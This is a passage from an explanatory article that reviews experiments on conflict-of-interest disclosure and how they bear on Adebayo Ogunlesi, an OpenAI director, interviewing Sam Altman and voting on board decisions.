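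Barrios and colleagues also ran their own survey experiment with economists and the American public. Participants read about a research finding, rated how much they believed it, and then learned of a conflict. On average, trust fell by 28%. The amount of money mattered surprisingly little, as a $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37% and a $1 million fee cut it by 44%. Control mattered more, with trust falling by 52% when a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the results.

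### What the experiments imply for the interview and the boardroom

Nobody has tested what happens when an interviewer discloses a conflict. At the summit, Altman made most of the claims, and everyone knew that he wanted to sell AI. Ogunlesi mainly chose the questions. A listener who did not know that Ogunlesi sat on OpenAI's board might have mistaken friendly questions for an outsider's approval, without necessarily believing anything false about AI. If people judge interviews as they judge research, they would care more about whether OpenAI had approved the questions in advance, which nobody has disclosed, than about the size of Ogunlesi's fortune.

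A fuller introduction might even have impressed the audience, since "head of GIP and a director of OpenAI" would probably sound to many people like a list of qualifications. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers of a sponsored blog post viewed the recommendation more favorably when the blogger disclosed the sponsorship, because they took the disclosure as a sign of expertise. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. That may be why Barrios and colleagues found a drop in trust, since they asked people directly how a conflict changed their views.

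A conflict of interest also does not guarantee soft treatment. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle (2014) checked whether News Corp. and Time Warner publications favored films from studios with the same owner, and found no evidence that they did. This finding may not apply to Ogunlesi, because critics have a reputation for independence to protect and he was on stage as a host.

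The coin-jar results apply less well to the boardroom. Estimators saw the jar briefly and had advice from one person, while OpenAI's directors can compare rival bids, hire their own experts and reject an offer. The experiments are evidence against relying on disclosure alone. They did not test disclosure followed by a decision in which the conflicted person takes no part.

One finding that does carry over is that people can trust advice less after a disclosure and yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they now know that refusing would deny the adviser a benefit. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed this in six experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure*. Directors who have just heard that a lease would profit a colleague may feel the same pressure. They would probably find it easier to say no if he left the room before they discussed it.

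The board studies also suggest that disclosure alone is not enough. Güner and colleagues identified most of the bankers from the companies' own proxy statements, so shareholders could have known who employed them, but the banks' extra lending still happened. The results from the medical journals and the *Trados* ruling are more hopeful, but they come from settings where someone could act on the information, by ignoring an article or suing.

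The other directors can act on what Ogunlesi tells them, but the public mostly cannot, and it has only general statements about OpenAI's conflict policy. Cain describes a relevant experiment he ran with Don Moore, one of the coin-jar researchers. They asked 112 students questions such as what the population of the United States is, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. Some students read a vague warning that the source "may have been trying" to influence them, and others learned exactly which way the source wanted to push them. Neither warning made a measurable difference, and the students' answers still followed the suggested numbers.
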